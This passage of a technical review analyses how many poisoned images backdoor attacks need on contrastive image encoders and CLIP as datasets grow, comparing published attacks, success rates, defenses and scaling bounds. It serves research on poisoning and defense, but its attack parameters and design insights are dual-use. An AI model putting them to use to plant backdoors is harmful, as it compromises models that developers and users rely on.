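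MoCo v2's training method may help the attacker as the dataset grows. It pushes each image's features away from a stored list of features from 65,536 other images. With 1,300 poisons, about 670 entries on that list would come from patched images on ImageNet-100, and about 66 on ImageNet-1k if the list was the same length. A rarer patch better distinguishes an image from the rest, so learning it reduces the training loss more. This is an inference from the training method, and nobody has measured the effect in these runs.

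Saha and colleagues report results for only one target and one patch, apparently from a single training run. When Tejankar and colleagues repeated a BYOL experiment on ImageNet-100, the result for one target changed by a factor of ten, so the 4.6-fold difference between two Rottweiler runs could be due to chance.

### Ten kinds of cat

The other ImageNet-1k experiment used the same number of poisons but spread them over ten categories: Persian cat, Siamese cat, tabby cat, tiger cat, Egyptian cat, cougar, tiger, lynx, snow leopard and jaguar. Saha and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the images in each category, about 130 per category, so the poison rate was again 0.1 percent. They wanted the model to classify patched pictures as cats in general, a group they call a superclass.

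Five of the ten categories with the most false positives were cats. Egyptian cat had the most, with 1,538, followed by tabby cat with 608 and tiger cat with 561. Together these three had 2,707 false positives, or about 5 percent of the validation set. Egyptian cat had one and a half times as many as Rottweiler, although 90 percent of its images were clean.

This comparison slightly favors the cats, because Egyptian cat was the best of ten possible targets, while Rottweiler was the only one in its experiment. There is also no clean figure for the cat categories. Even so, the result suggests that an attack need not poison most of a labeled category. On ImageNet-100, poisoning 5 percent of one category (65 images) had almost no effect. Here 10 percent was enough, presumably because another 1,170 poisons showed similar animals.

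The encoder is trained without category labels, so the attack's success probably depends on how many poisons fall among images that the encoder represents similarly, whatever their labels. The poisoned share of the target category, by contrast, depends on how broadly the category is defined. For example, the Rottweiler attack poisoned all of the Rottweiler images but less than 1 percent of the dog images.

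Attacks on several categories can also interfere with one another. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* tested a newer attack with a separate trigger for each target category and half of each category poisoned. The attack's success rate fell as the number of targets rose, which the paper attributes to the targets competing for the network's capacity. The cat attack may have avoided this competition because its poisons targeted one broad group.

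### A cleaner repetition

A better test would evaluate both encoders on the same downstream task. Every image in ImageNet-100 is also in ImageNet-1k, so a researcher could train one encoder on each dataset and then fit a probe to each for the same 100 categories, using the same labeled images and the same 5,000 validation images. The chance level and the dog breeds included would then be the same for both. The existing ImageNet-1k encoder would need a new probe but no retraining.

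The poisons should stay fixed too, which could be done by putting the same 1,300 patched images in both datasets. The number of passes over the data should be equal, with a separate run that matches the number of training steps instead.

Computing time is the main obstacle. At the speed of the ImageNet-100 runs, 200 passes over ImageNet-1k would take about five days on two graphics cards. Testing ten targets once each at a single dose would take about fifty days.

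Such a test would still cover only dilution by images of other things, because ImageNet-1k has no additional Rottweiler category. A web crawl would also collect clean pictures of the target. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* attributes the failure of another attack, PoisonedEncoder, to such pictures. That attack never beat random guessing on CIFAR-10 when the target was "truck", a category with thousands of clean training images. The cat experiment suggests that a clean majority doesn't always stop SSL-Backdoor. Measuring the effect would require adding clean images of the target in stages while keeping everything else the same.

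## Later attacks on image-only training, and one that varied dataset size

When Saha and colleagues trained MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100 with about 650 poisons, SSL-Backdoor succeeded on roughly 10 percent of patched images. Later attacks with the same number of poisons have reached 85 to 96 percent, so the required count P* depends on how the attacker makes the poisons as well as on the size of the dataset. The researchers who developed one of these attacks also tested it on pretraining sets of different sizes. Their results support a weaker conclusion than the one they drew, which was that size doesn't matter.

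### Stronger attacks at the same dose

Random cropping in this kind of training often cuts off a small patch. Li, Pang and colleagues, in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, suspect that this is why SSL-Backdoor performs poorly. To test this, they put the patch in the lower right corner of every poisoned image instead of at a random position, and success fell to about the level of random guessing. Their attack, CTRL, replaces the patch with a faint repeating pattern across the whole image, so that every crop contains some of it.

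*CorruptEncoder* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) kept the patch and exploited the cropping. Each poisoned image shows an object from the target category with the patch some distance away. One cropped view then often contains the object while the other contains the patch, and training makes the features of the two views more similar. The attacker needs only about three photographs of the target.

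This finding is compatible with Saha and colleagues' results, although they tested and rejected a similar cropping explanation for SSL-Backdoor. In their test, both views could show the dog, so the encoder could match them by the dog and ignore the patch. In a CorruptEncoder poison, the view with the patch often has no dog, so the encoder has little besides the patch to match.

The third attack, from *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, addresses the problem that the features of a test image's subject, such as a panda, may outweigh the patch. It trains the encoder on poisoned images that place the patch on pictures of unrelated things, so that the encoder learns to ignore whatever surrounds the patch.

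The table compares each attack with SSL-Backdoor as measured in the same paper. SimCLR is another view-matching method. The counts for CTRL are calculated from its stated poison rate.

| Attack | Dataset and method | Poison count | Poison rate | Attack success rate | SSL-Backdoor, same dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 500 | 1% | 85.3% | 33.2% |
| CTRL | CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 500 | 1% | 68.8% | 4.2% |
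| CTRL | ImageNet-100 (64 pixels), SimCLR | about 1,300 | 1% | 20.4% | 10.2% |
| CorruptEncoder | ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 | 650 | 0.5% | 96.2% | 5.5% |
| Noisy Alignment | ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 | about 650 | 0.5% | 84.8% | 50.9% |

CTRL's advantage is larger when measured by the number of poisoned images needed. Li and colleagues also tried CTRL at lower poison rates on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 tiny images in 100 categories. It succeeded 12 percent of the time with 50 poisoned images (a rate of 0.1 percent), 34 percent with 150, 59 percent with 250 and 69 percent with 500. SSL-Backdoor succeeded 4.2 percent of the time with 500, so CTRL did better with a tenth as many. In P* = c · N^a, the constant c therefore differs by more than a factor of ten between two attacks on the same dataset. If a were 1, making the dataset ten times larger would raise the required count about as much as switching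 from CTRL to SSL-Backdoor.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, so a poison rate of 1 percent means 500 poisons in either dataset. But a category has 5,000 images in CIFAR-10 and 500 in CIFAR-100, so the poisons make up 10 percent of the target category in CIFAR-10 and all of it in CIFAR-100. If the poisoned share of the category were the deciding factor, the attacks should have been much stronger on CIFAR-100.

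SSL-Backdoor's success rates with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam (another view-matching method) fell sharply, from 33, 46 and 53 percent on CIFAR-10 to 4, 6 and 5 percent on CIFAR-100. The success rate of random guessing also falls, from 10 percent to 1 percent, so relative to chance the results barely changed. They were 3.3, 4.6 and 5.3 times chance on CIFAR-10 and 4.2, 6.3 and 4.9 times chance on CIFAR-100. CTRL's success rates, by contrast, changed only modestly given the tenfold increase in categories, from 85, 62 and 75 percent to 69, 42 and 84 percent.

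This fits the idea that a weak trigger only raises the target's score, while a strong one overrides the rest of the image. SSL-Backdoor's drop to 2 percent on ImageNet-1k is therefore probably a poor predictor of how well a stronger attack would work there.

### Success rates that differ between papers

Measured success rates for SSL-Backdoor vary widely. With MoCo v2, ImageNet-100 and about 650 poisoned images, Zhang and colleagues measured 5.5 percent, Saha and colleagues 9.3 percent, and Tejankar and colleagues 14.2 percent, while *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* reports 50.9 percent.

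Better encoders don't explain the gap between the lowest figure and the highest, since both poisoned encoders classified about 70 percent of ordinary images correctly. The choice of target probably isn't the whole explanation either, because none of the ten targets in the original MoCo v2 runs exceeded 30 percent. The Noisy Alignment runs made 300 passes over the data instead of 200, used a 50-pixel patch instead of Zhang and colleagues' 40-pixel patch, and rescaled all features to the same length before fitting the linear probe. Any of these differences may have helped the attack, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

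The disagreement matters for P*. If the standard is 50 percent success, 650 poisons were enough in the Noisy Alignment set-up, but 1,300 were too few in the set-up of Saha and colleagues, where the success rate was 34 percent. Differences in training and evaluation alone have changed the required count by at least a factor of two.

CorruptEncoder's results also vary. Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 96.2 percent on ImageNet-100, but an improved version of the attack reached only 55.1 percent in *Noisy Alignment*'s comparison. Longer training may be one reason, since its success rate rose to between 60 and 80 percent within the first 50 to 100 passes and then often declined. *Noisy Alignment* tentatively suggests that MoCo v2 and similar methods keep spreading images apart in the later passes, which weakens the association between the trigger and the target.

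Extra exposures can weaken a backdoor, though in the BYOL run that Tejankar and colleagues followed, they only stopped helping. An estimate for a large dataset therefore can't assume that enough exposures will eventually make the attack work.

The disagreement about CTRL probably comes from one setting, blur. Many training recipes blur some of the views, which erases a faint pattern more easily than a colored patch. Li and colleagues don't include blur in their list of image alterations. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* found that CTRL had a success rate of 22 percent with blur and 81 percent without it, close to the 85 percent Li and colleagues had reported. With BYOL, the figures were 13 and 68 percent. On ImageNet-100 with blur, CTRL's success rate never exceeded 5 percent.

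Cropping affects CorruptEncoder similarly. Zhang and colleagues changed MoCo v2 to take both views from nearby parts of the picture, so that one view was unlikely to show the object while the other showed the patch. With the same 650 poisons, the attack's success fell from 89.9 percent to 0.9 percent, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 60.8 to 56.2 percent. A developer can therefore greatly raise the number of poisons needed without adding clean data, although this particular change makes the encoder worse.

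Filtering also means the encoder sees fewer poisons than the attacker supplies. Zhang and colleagues found that PatchSearch, a filter designed by Tejankar and colleagues, caught 84 percent of SSL-Backdoor's poisons and 37 percent of CorruptEncoder's. Out of 650 poisons for each attack, about 106 of SSL-Backdoor's and 409 of CorruptEncoder's would have remained in the training set.

(Some of the published counts are also unreliable. Half a percent of CIFAR-10 is 250 images. Li and colleagues give it as 100, and the Noisy Alignment paper gives it as about 2,500, which is really 5 percent of the dataset and half of one category. Comparisons within each of these papers still hold, but a reader who combined their CIFAR-10 counts could be off by a factor of 25.)

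### Pretraining sets of different sizes

Zhang and colleagues tested CorruptEncoder by pretraining on several ImageNet subsets of different sizes. None overlapped with ImageNet100-B, the 100 categories on which they trained and tested the linear probe. The attack's success rate stayed high at every size, and the poisoned encoders were about as accurate as clean ones on ordinary images. They concluded that CorruptEncoder is "agnostic" to the size of the pretraining set, the network architecture and the training method.

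This test varied dataset size, which the ImageNet-100 experiments with SSL-Backdoor did not. But it is unclear from the description whether the poison count or the poison rate stayed the same as the subsets grew. The default setting is "650 poisoned images (poisoning ratio 0.5%)", but 650 images are 0.5% of a dataset only if it has about 130,000 images.

The conclusion depends on which of the two readings is correct. If the rate stayed at 0.5 percent, steady success rules out only exponents above 1, where the number of poisons needed grows faster than the dataset. An attacker facing a billion images could still need 5 million poisons.

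If the count stayed at 650, the result is more interesting, because the poison rate fell as the subsets grew and the attack survived. How much this excludes depends on the margin the attack had to begin with. Let D be the fixed dose, P*₀ the required count in the smallest subset, and N₀ and N₁ the sizes of the smallest and largest subsets. The required count in the largest subset is P*₀ · (N₁/N₀)^a, and success there means that this is no more than D. Solving for the exponent gives

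a ≤ log(D / P*₀) / log(N₁ / N₀)

Suppose, for example, that the attack needed 325 poisons in the smallest subset and that the largest subset was four times as big. Success with 650 poisons in the largest subset would then rule out exponents above 0.5, but not lower ones. A smaller P*₀ makes the test weaker, because 650 poisons then exceeds the number needed in the smallest subset by a wider margin.

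The dose in CorruptEncoder's test of dataset size was probably saturated, like the 300 poisons in Carlini and Terzis's experiments on CLIP. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 1 percent, or from about 130 to 1,300 images, and success rose quickly and then leveled off. It was already 89.9 percent at the default dose of 650 images, so P* for a standard of 80 percent was below 650. Repeating the size test with 130 or 200 poisons would have been more informative.

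Noisy Alignment's success rate passed 50 percent at a poison rate of 0.2 percent, or about 250 images. This gives a rough idea of where a threshold for a modern attack might lie, although this figure too comes from only one dataset size.

The range of dataset sizes was also narrow. If the subsets came from ImageNet-1k, excluding the 100 test categories leaves at most about 1.15 million images, nine times as many as in ImageNet-100. A billion images is about 870 times that. If the required poison count grows as dataset size to the power 0.3, it would roughly double over the ninefold increase, which could easily go unnoticed if the dose was already saturated. It would then grow another seven- or eightfold by a billion images. With an exponent of 0.5, the count would triple over the ninefold increase and then grow by a factor of about 30. So even if a fixed count worked equally well at every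 size tested, the count required at a billion images would remain uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

The larger subsets added no clean pictures of the default target, "African hunting dog", because it was one of the ImageNet100-B categories, which Zhang and colleagues had kept out of the pretraining subsets. The added images therefore diluted the poisons only with pictures of other things. This is the easier kind of dilution for an attacker, as it was in the step from ImageNet-100 to ImageNet-1k.

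Another of their experiments partly fills this gap by targeting a category that the pretraining set did contain, "Greater Swiss Mountain dog", with about 1,300 ordinary images. They added the 650 poisons to these, and the attack succeeded 96.2 percent of the time, more often than with the hunting dog. Having twice as many clean target images as poisons evidently didn't stop it. The targets differ, so the higher success rate isn't evidence that the clean images helped the attack.

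Clean pictures of the target category might have helped CorruptEncoder, though. The attack ties the trigger to a few example objects, and it fails if the developer's classifier doesn't recognize those objects as members of the category, a limitation Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Clean pictures teach the encoder what the category looks like, which should make such failures rarer. But they may weaken the backdoor in SSL-Backdoor. Adding the same picture could therefore reduce the number of poisoned images CorruptEncoder needs and increase the number SSL-Backdoor needs, in which case no single exponent would describe how that number changes with dataset size in image-only training.

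Zhang and colleagues also varied the kind of images used for pretraining, with MSCOCO, which contains everyday scenes with several objects in each, and SUN397, which contains places such as rooms and landscapes. They again used ImageNet100-B as the target task.

| Pretraining set | MoCo v2, attack success rate | MSF, attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A different 100 categories of ImageNet | 96.9% | 91.0% |
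| MSCOCO | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| SUN397 | 93.2% | 99.8% |

The attack worked both on ImageNet pictures, which mostly show a single object in the middle, and on web pictures, which often don't. It also worked on a mediocre encoder, a MoCo v2 model trained on SUN397 that classified only 48.4 percent of ordinary test images correctly. But every success rate is above 90 percent, so the number of poisoned images required could differ several-fold between these datasets without being visible in the table.

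### Which images carry the trigger

Attackers who poison the same number of images can also get different results depending on which images they choose. In *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who has a copy of an unlabeled dataset, adds a trigger to some of the images and passes the dataset on. Without labels, this attacker can't look up which images belong to a given category, such as Rottweilers. Picking at random spreads the trigger over every category, and Saha and colleagues had already found that this does little damage even with 6,500 images.

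The solution is to pick similar images, which usually belong to the same category. Wang and colleagues first clustered the CIFAR-10 images using features from a pretrained encoder. In a good run, 87 percent of the chosen images shared a category, compared with 10 percent for random selection. In one bad run the figure was 45 percent, and occasionally it was as low as 20 percent. With the same number of poisons, the attack was effective after the good run but sometimes failed after a bad one.

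Their second method starts from information theory. Let X be an image and let S be 1 if the image is a poison and 0 if it isn't. They propose choosing the poisons that maximize the mutual information

I(X;S) = H(X) − H(X|S)

where H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The idea is that a trigger is easy to learn when knowing S tells you a lot about the image.

Taken literally, this formula can't be used to rank the candidates. Once the attacker has chosen the poisons, each image fully determines whether it is one, so I(X;S) equals H(S), which depends only on the poison rate. Any 650 images out of 127,000 give the same value. Wang and colleagues then replace the formula with a score based on an encoder's features, which introduces the preference for similar images. The score is high when the poisons are close to one another and far from the most similar clean images. Even if the derivation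 is loose, selection by this score beat random selection by a large margin on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100.

On CIFAR-10, the attack worked better when the score used both the poisons' closeness to each other and their distance from clean images than when it used either alone. This is indirect evidence that clean images weaken the attack when they look like the poisons. If so, the number of such images in a larger dataset would matter more than its total size.

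A larger dataset could both help and hinder the attacker in this study. A billion images contain many groups of near-identical pictures that are tighter than those in ImageNet-100, which makes good poisons easier to find, but they also contain more clean lookalikes. Someone who posts images on the web and waits for a crawler faces only the disadvantage, because they can't search the finished dataset.

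However, more similar poisons don't always work better. Li and colleagues compared three ways of choosing CTRL's poisons from the target category: at random, from the most typical images, or from images spread evenly across the category's variety. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the success rates were 85, 57 and 31 percent respectively, so random images beat the most typical ones, even though the typical ones were the most alike.

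On CIFAR-100, the ranking of the three selection methods changed from one training method to another. At a poison rate of 1 percent, the attacker needs 500 poisons, and the category has only 500 training images, so all three should have selected the same images. Yet their success rates with SimSiam ranged from 54 to 84 percent. Unless some of the poisons came from outside the category, that spread is chance variation between training runs, and some of the CIFAR-10 differences could be too.

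Zhang and colleagues also found that some variety in the poisons helped the attack. They made all 650 of their standard poisons from three pictures of the target, which gave a success rate of 72.1 percent when the task was to recognize breeds of cats and dogs. They then replaced some of these with poisons made from additional pictures of the target, keeping the total at 0.5 percent of the dataset. One additional picture raised the success rate to 79.7 percent, five to 93.6 percent and ten to 97.9 percent.

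## CLIP: fixed numbers of poisons in growing image-text datasets

It is unclear whether CorruptEncoder's test of dataset size held the poison count or the poison rate constant. Two experiments on CLIP avoid this problem by keeping the poison count fixed while adding clean image-caption pairs, up to 3 million of them. A few hundred poisons were enough for the attack to succeed at that size, but the scaling exponent remains almost as uncertain as before.

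### Training on images and captions

CLIP trains two networks together. One turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training takes a batch of image-caption pairs from the web and adjusts both networks so that each image's vector moves toward its own caption's vector and away from those of the other captions in the batch. For n pairs with image vectors u and caption vectors v, all scaled to length one, training minimizes

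L = −(1/2n) Σ_j [ log( e^(u_j·v_j/τ) / Σ_k e^(u_j·v_k/τ) ) + log( e^(u_j·v_j/τ) / Σ_k e^(u_k·v_j/τ) ) ]

The first logarithm rewards the model for matching image j to its caption, and the second for matching caption j to its image. The model also learns the temperature τ, which controls how much small differences in similarity affect both terms.

A trained CLIP model can classify images without a linear probe, using a method called zero-shot classification. The developer writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a banana", and the model picks the category whose caption vector is closest to the image's vector. Unless noted otherwise, the success rates below are for zero-shot classification into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, where random guessing would score 0.1 percent.

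### What captions give the attacker

In SSL-Backdoor, the attacker puts the patch on pictures of Rottweilers and relies on the encoder learning to group those pictures together. An attacker who supplies captions can put the patch on any picture and name the target in the caption, so the number of pictures in the target category no longer limits the attacker. The loss then pulls the patched image directly toward the target's caption, which is why, according to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), extremely low poison rates can create a strong association.

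Carlini and Terzis point out that the loss also falls if the text network moves the caption's vector toward the image's, which leaves the image encoder unharmed. They therefore used a variety of captions that mention the target, reasoning that the model can more easily move the poisoned image's vector than the vectors of all those captions.

Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, measured how much the false captions add to the attack's success rate. They poisoned 1,500 of 3 million pairs, with "banana" as the target. The attack succeeded 99.9 percent of the time with false captions on random images, and 83.6 percent of the time when they patched only images whose captions already mentioned bananas and left those captions unchanged.

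The difference was larger in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025), which used 2.3 million training pairs. With false captions, a poison rate of 0.01 percent (about 230 images) gave 100 percent success. With unchanged captions, 0.07 percent (about 1,600 images) gave 95 percent. With a vision transformer instead of a ResNet-50 as the image encoder, unchanged captions gave only 19 percent success at a poison rate of 0.07 percent, while false captions still gave 99.8 percent at 0.1 percent.

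Even with unchanged captions, the attack on the ResNet-50 did much better than SSL-Backdoor, which reached 34 percent with 1,300 poisons in the far smaller ImageNet-100. In both cases the attacker could only patch genuine pictures of the target. A likely reason for the difference is that CLIP's captions already label the banana pictures with the word "banana", whereas an image-only encoder has to learn the category from the pictures alone.

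The comparison is loose, though, because most image-only experiments used a linear probe. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor can work in zero-shot classification even when a linear probe on the same model is unaffected, and they don't know why. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned image encoder on 50,000 labeled images, the attack's success rate fell to about zero. Some of CLIP's apparent vulnerability may therefore come from the matching of images with captions, which image-only training doesn't have.

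Captions explain why the constant c in P* = c · N^a is small for CLIP, but they don't tell us the exponent a.

### 300 poisons and the backdoor z-score

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images, with a patch that covered less than 1 percent of the picture. At a poison rate of 0.01 percent, or 300 images, the backdoor succeeded about 50 percent of the time. (They give their lowest rate as 0.0005 percent, which would be 15 images, but their graph starts at 150, so 0.005 percent is probably what they meant.)

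Each rate took 32 trained models, and the whole experiment took about 10,000 GPU-hours. Repeating it for several dataset sizes would have been too expensive, so they devised a steadier measure that needs only eight models per setting. This measure, the backdoor z-score, is based on how much more alike two images become when both carry the patch:

z = (s_patched − s_plain) / σ

Here s_patched is the average cosine similarity between the features of two patched images, s_plain is the average for two ordinary images, and σ is the standard deviation of the similarities between ordinary images. With 300 poisons, s_patched was 0.78 and s_plain was about 0.1, a difference of five standard deviations.

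(The printed definition divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation. The figures above imply a σ of about 0.14, and dividing by its square would give a score near 37. The published scores are around 5, so the definition probably contains a slip.)

The z-score is a reasonable substitute for the success rate, but it measures how close together patched images end up, not whether they end up at the target. It also can't exceed about 6.6 for this model, because cosine similarity can't exceed 1. A score of 5, about three quarters of that maximum, corresponded to a success rate of only about 50 percent. Carlini and Terzis found that the chance of two images getting the same label rises exponentially with their similarity, so a small drop in z could accompany a considerable drop in the success rate.

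### What the two lines show about P*

Carlini and Terzis tested the effect of dataset size by shrinking the dataset, because enlarging it would have cost too much. As the dataset grew, the attack's strength stayed level with 300 poisons but fell with 75 once the dataset passed a million pairs. In other runs on the full 3 million pairs, the z-score was about 5 with 300 poisons and 2.5 with 75. They suggest that above some threshold number of poisons, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack.

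These results fit a constant poison rate, but they also fit a very wide range of other exponents. Let P* be the number of poisons that gives the attack its full strength. Then P* was at most 75 at one million pairs, more than 75 at two million and at most 300 at three million. It therefore grew less than fourfold between two and three million pairs, so 1.5^a is less than 4, which gives

a < log 4 / log 1.5 ≈ 3.4

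At the other extreme, P* might have been 74 at one million pairs and 76 at two million, which would put *a* barely above zero. So the experiment sets an upper limit on the count required at 3 million pairs, but it doesn't show whether the required count stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, rises in proportion to it, or rises even faster.

Carlini and Terzis made 30 passes over the data in every experiment, which may also have helped keep the results level. At every dataset size, 300 poisons gave 9,000 exposures, while the number of training steps grew from about 1,500 at 50,000 pairs to 88,000 at 3 million.

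Dilution may also have helped the attacker by spreading the poisons across more batches. When several poisons share a batch, the loss pushes each patched image away from the other poisons' captions, even though those captions name the same target. With 300 poisons and batches of 1,024 pairs, an average batch contained six poisons when the dataset had 50,000 pairs and 0.1 when it had 3 million, so this interference nearly disappears in a large dataset. That follows from the loss, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect.

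The choice of attack may have made the threshold harder to see. In the size test, the patch was always in the upper left corner. Carlini and Terzis also tried random positions, but only on the full dataset. There, 75 poisons had almost no effect, but doses above 300 worked much better than with the patch in the corner. The random-position attack would be ideal for tracking P* across dataset sizes because it goes from almost no effect to a very strong one over a short range of doses.

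### The same dose under other training recipes

Later studies repeated the patch attack on datasets of about the same size and got much higher success rates.

| Study | Pairs | Poison count | Passes | Batch size | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 3 million | 300 | 30 | 1,024 | about 50% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2.3 million | about 230 | 30 | 1,024 | 100% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 3 million | 75 | 64 | 128 | 95.3% |
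| Bansal and colleagues | 3 million | 300 | 64 | 128 | 98.1% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 3 million | 1,500 | 64 | 128 | 99.9% |

More exposures can't explain the difference in success, since Bansal and colleagues' 75 poisons had 4,800 exposures, about half as many as the 300 poisons that succeeded only 50 percent of the time. Batch size and the number of passes don't explain everything either, because Huang and colleagues used the same values as Carlini and Terzis. The studies also differed in their optimizer (the rule for updating the network) and their captions. The later studies modeled their captions on the phrases used in zero-shot classification, while Carlini and Terzis took theirs from the training data.

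At the same dataset size, P* for 50 percent success was about 300 in one set-up and below 75 in another. With an exponent of 0.5, changing P* by that much would take a sixteenfold increase in data. Comparing different studies at different dataset sizes is therefore a poor way to estimate the exponent.

The poison rate also predicts success poorly across studies. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports 49 percent success at a rate of 0.15 percent, 15 times the rate at which Carlini and Terzis got about the same result. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, measured 93 percent success with 0.5 percent of a million pairs poisoned. When they poisoned 5 percent of MSCOCO and of Visual Genome, the patch succeeded 31 percent of the time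 on MSCOCO and 7 percent on Visual Genome. A different trigger, a faint picture blended over the whole image, reached 93 and 87 percent on those datasets, so the models could learn a backdoor but learned the patch poorly.

### 1,500 poisons, before and after cleaning

Bansal and colleagues ran the other test with a fixed count. They put 1,500 poisons into datasets of 500,000, 1.5 million and 3 million pairs, and the attack succeeded 99.7, 98.9 and 99.9 percent of the time. These results can't show whether the attack needs a constant count or a constant rate, because 1,500 poisons would be enough at every size in either case. They also found that 75 poisons were enough for 95 percent success at 3 million pairs. If the attack needs a constant rate and 75 is exactly the required count at that size, it needs about 13 poisons at 500,000 pairs. In that case, 1,500 is 120 times the required count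 at the smallest size and 20 times at the largest.

After training, Bansal and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning each model on 100,000 clean pairs, with an added loss that matches altered versions of the same image and of the same caption. This lowered the success rates from their ceiling, so differences between the dataset sizes became visible. The attack still succeeded 24.7 percent of the time in the model trained on 500,000 pairs, 10.9 percent at 1.5 million and 7.7 percent at 3 million.

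The trend is probably real but smaller than these figures suggest, because the weight on the added loss seems to have varied. Bansal and colleagues write that the weight was 1 in this test, and that raising it to 8 reduced the 24.7 percent to 14. But elsewhere they report the same 7.7 percent for 3 million pairs with a weight of 8, and 10.5 percent with a weight of 1. Six times as much training data therefore reduced the remaining success from 24.7 to 10.5 percent at a weight of 1, and from 14 to 7.7 percent at a weight of 8.

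They also cleaned models trained on 3 million pairs with fewer poisons. After cleaning, the attack success rate was 3.7 percent with 300 poisons and 7.7 percent with 1,500. At a weight of 8, cutting the poison rate sixfold by adding clean data roughly halved the remaining attack success, and cutting it fivefold by removing poisons did about the same. This would be expected if the backdoor's survival depends on the poison rate, even if planting it takes only a certain number of poisons. These are single runs, so the agreement could be luck, but it suggests that planting a backdoor and keeping it through cleaning might have different exponents.

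A fixed number of poisons may also be easier to filter out of a larger dataset, because the poison rate is lower. The method of Huang and colleagues compares each image's features with those of a random batch and flags images that have no close neighbors. At a rate of 0.01 percent, a poison in a batch of 1,024 pairs has about a 90 percent chance of being the only one. At higher rates, poisons have one another as neighbors and stand out less, although the method still worked at rates of up to 10 percent. When Huang and colleagues removed the 10 percent of pairs that the method rated most suspicious and retrained, the patch attack's success fell from 100 percent to zero.

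### Larger models

Carlini and Terzis also varied model size. They never managed to backdoor a model with 1 million parameters. With 5 million parameters, the z-score was 5.4 in some runs and 0.3 in others, and with 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. Larger models were also more accurate, which fits the image-only result that a backdoor grows stronger as the encoder improves.

Developers usually train larger models on larger datasets, so if larger models need fewer poisons, P* could grow more slowly in practice than in a test that changes only the dataset. But the attack was already reliable on a model with 30 million parameters, which is small by current standards, so larger models may not make it much easier. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

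Architecture can matter more than size. Huang and colleagues did a rough search for the lowest poison rate at which each trigger worked, and for the patch they used 0.1 percent on the vision transformer and 0.01 percent on the smaller ResNet-50. The other triggers didn't consistently work better on either network. At 0.1 percent, a slight warping of the picture succeeded 84 percent of the time on the ResNet-50 and 12 percent on the transformer, while the blended trigger succeeded 76 percent of the time on the ResNet-50 and 96 percent on the transformer.

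### Poisoning a single image

Targeted poisoning uses no trigger. The attacker adds copies of one image with false captions to the training data, to make the model misclassify that image alone. Carlini and Terzis succeeded 40 percent of the time with three poisons in the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions. The same attack succeeded 20 percent of the time with 15 poisons in a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, another collection of captioned web photographs.

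They comment that poisoning the larger dataset "isn't much harder", but by these figures it was. The poison rate was one in a million in both cases, so going from three poisons to 15 should have left success at 40 percent if the attack needed a constant rate, and raised it if the attack needed a constant count. Instead, success halved. To reach 40 percent, the attack needed no more than three poisons at 3 million pairs and presumably more than 15 at 15 million, which implies an exponent above 1.

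The evidence for such a high exponent is weak. Each success rate was estimated from 32 trained models, so the two results correspond to roughly 13 and 6 successes, and a gap that large would occur by chance 5 to 10 percent of the time. The datasets also differ in more than size. *ToxicTextCLIP* compared a million pairs from each and found that backdoors triggered by words in a caption needed more poisons on YFCC, up to 250 compared with 50 to 75 on the other dataset. The paper attributes this to YFCC's noisier data.

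But noise may not explain the result for single images. *ToxicTextCLIP* also tested targeted poisoning on 24 images, with 35 poisons for each. An older version of the attack, which used ordinary captions of the target category, succeeded on 15 of the 24 images with Conceptual Captions and 16 with YFCC. The noisier dataset was therefore no harder to poison in this way when the two were the same size. The test used only one dose, well above the three poisons in the earlier test, but the result makes it more plausible that size is the cause.

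Dilution may also weaken targeted poisoning more than it weakens a backdoor. If the target image shows a dog, a larger dataset will contain more correctly captioned images of similar dogs, and training on them teaches the model to match the target image with "dog" again. Hardly any clean image contains the backdoor's patch, so clean data does much less to undo the backdoor. If this is right, the exponent is higher for targeted poisoning, and the 20 percent result on YFCC isn't good evidence about backdoors.

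### Nothing above 15 million pairs

No published experiment seems to have poisoned CLIP's pretraining on more than 15 million pairs. The YFCC runs from 2021 are still the largest, and they tested only targeted poisoning. Recent experiments are mostly smaller. *ToxicTextCLIP* and Zhang, Gao and colleagues used at most a million pairs, while Huang and colleagues used 2.3 million for their main experiments and repeated some of them on CC12M, which has about 12 million. The obvious reason is the compute required. At the speed of the YFCC runs, training one model on 400 million pairs, the size of the original CLIP dataset, would take about 16,000 GPU-hours, and training 32 models would take about half a million.

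Bansal and colleagues added a backdoor to a CLIP model that had already been pretrained on 400 million pairs by fine-tuning it on another 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The poison rate in that stage was 0.3 percent, and the attack had a success rate of 94.6 percent. The result shows that someone who controls the fine-tuning data can add a backdoor to a large model, but not that 1,500 poisons would work if they were mixed into the 400 million pretraining pairs.

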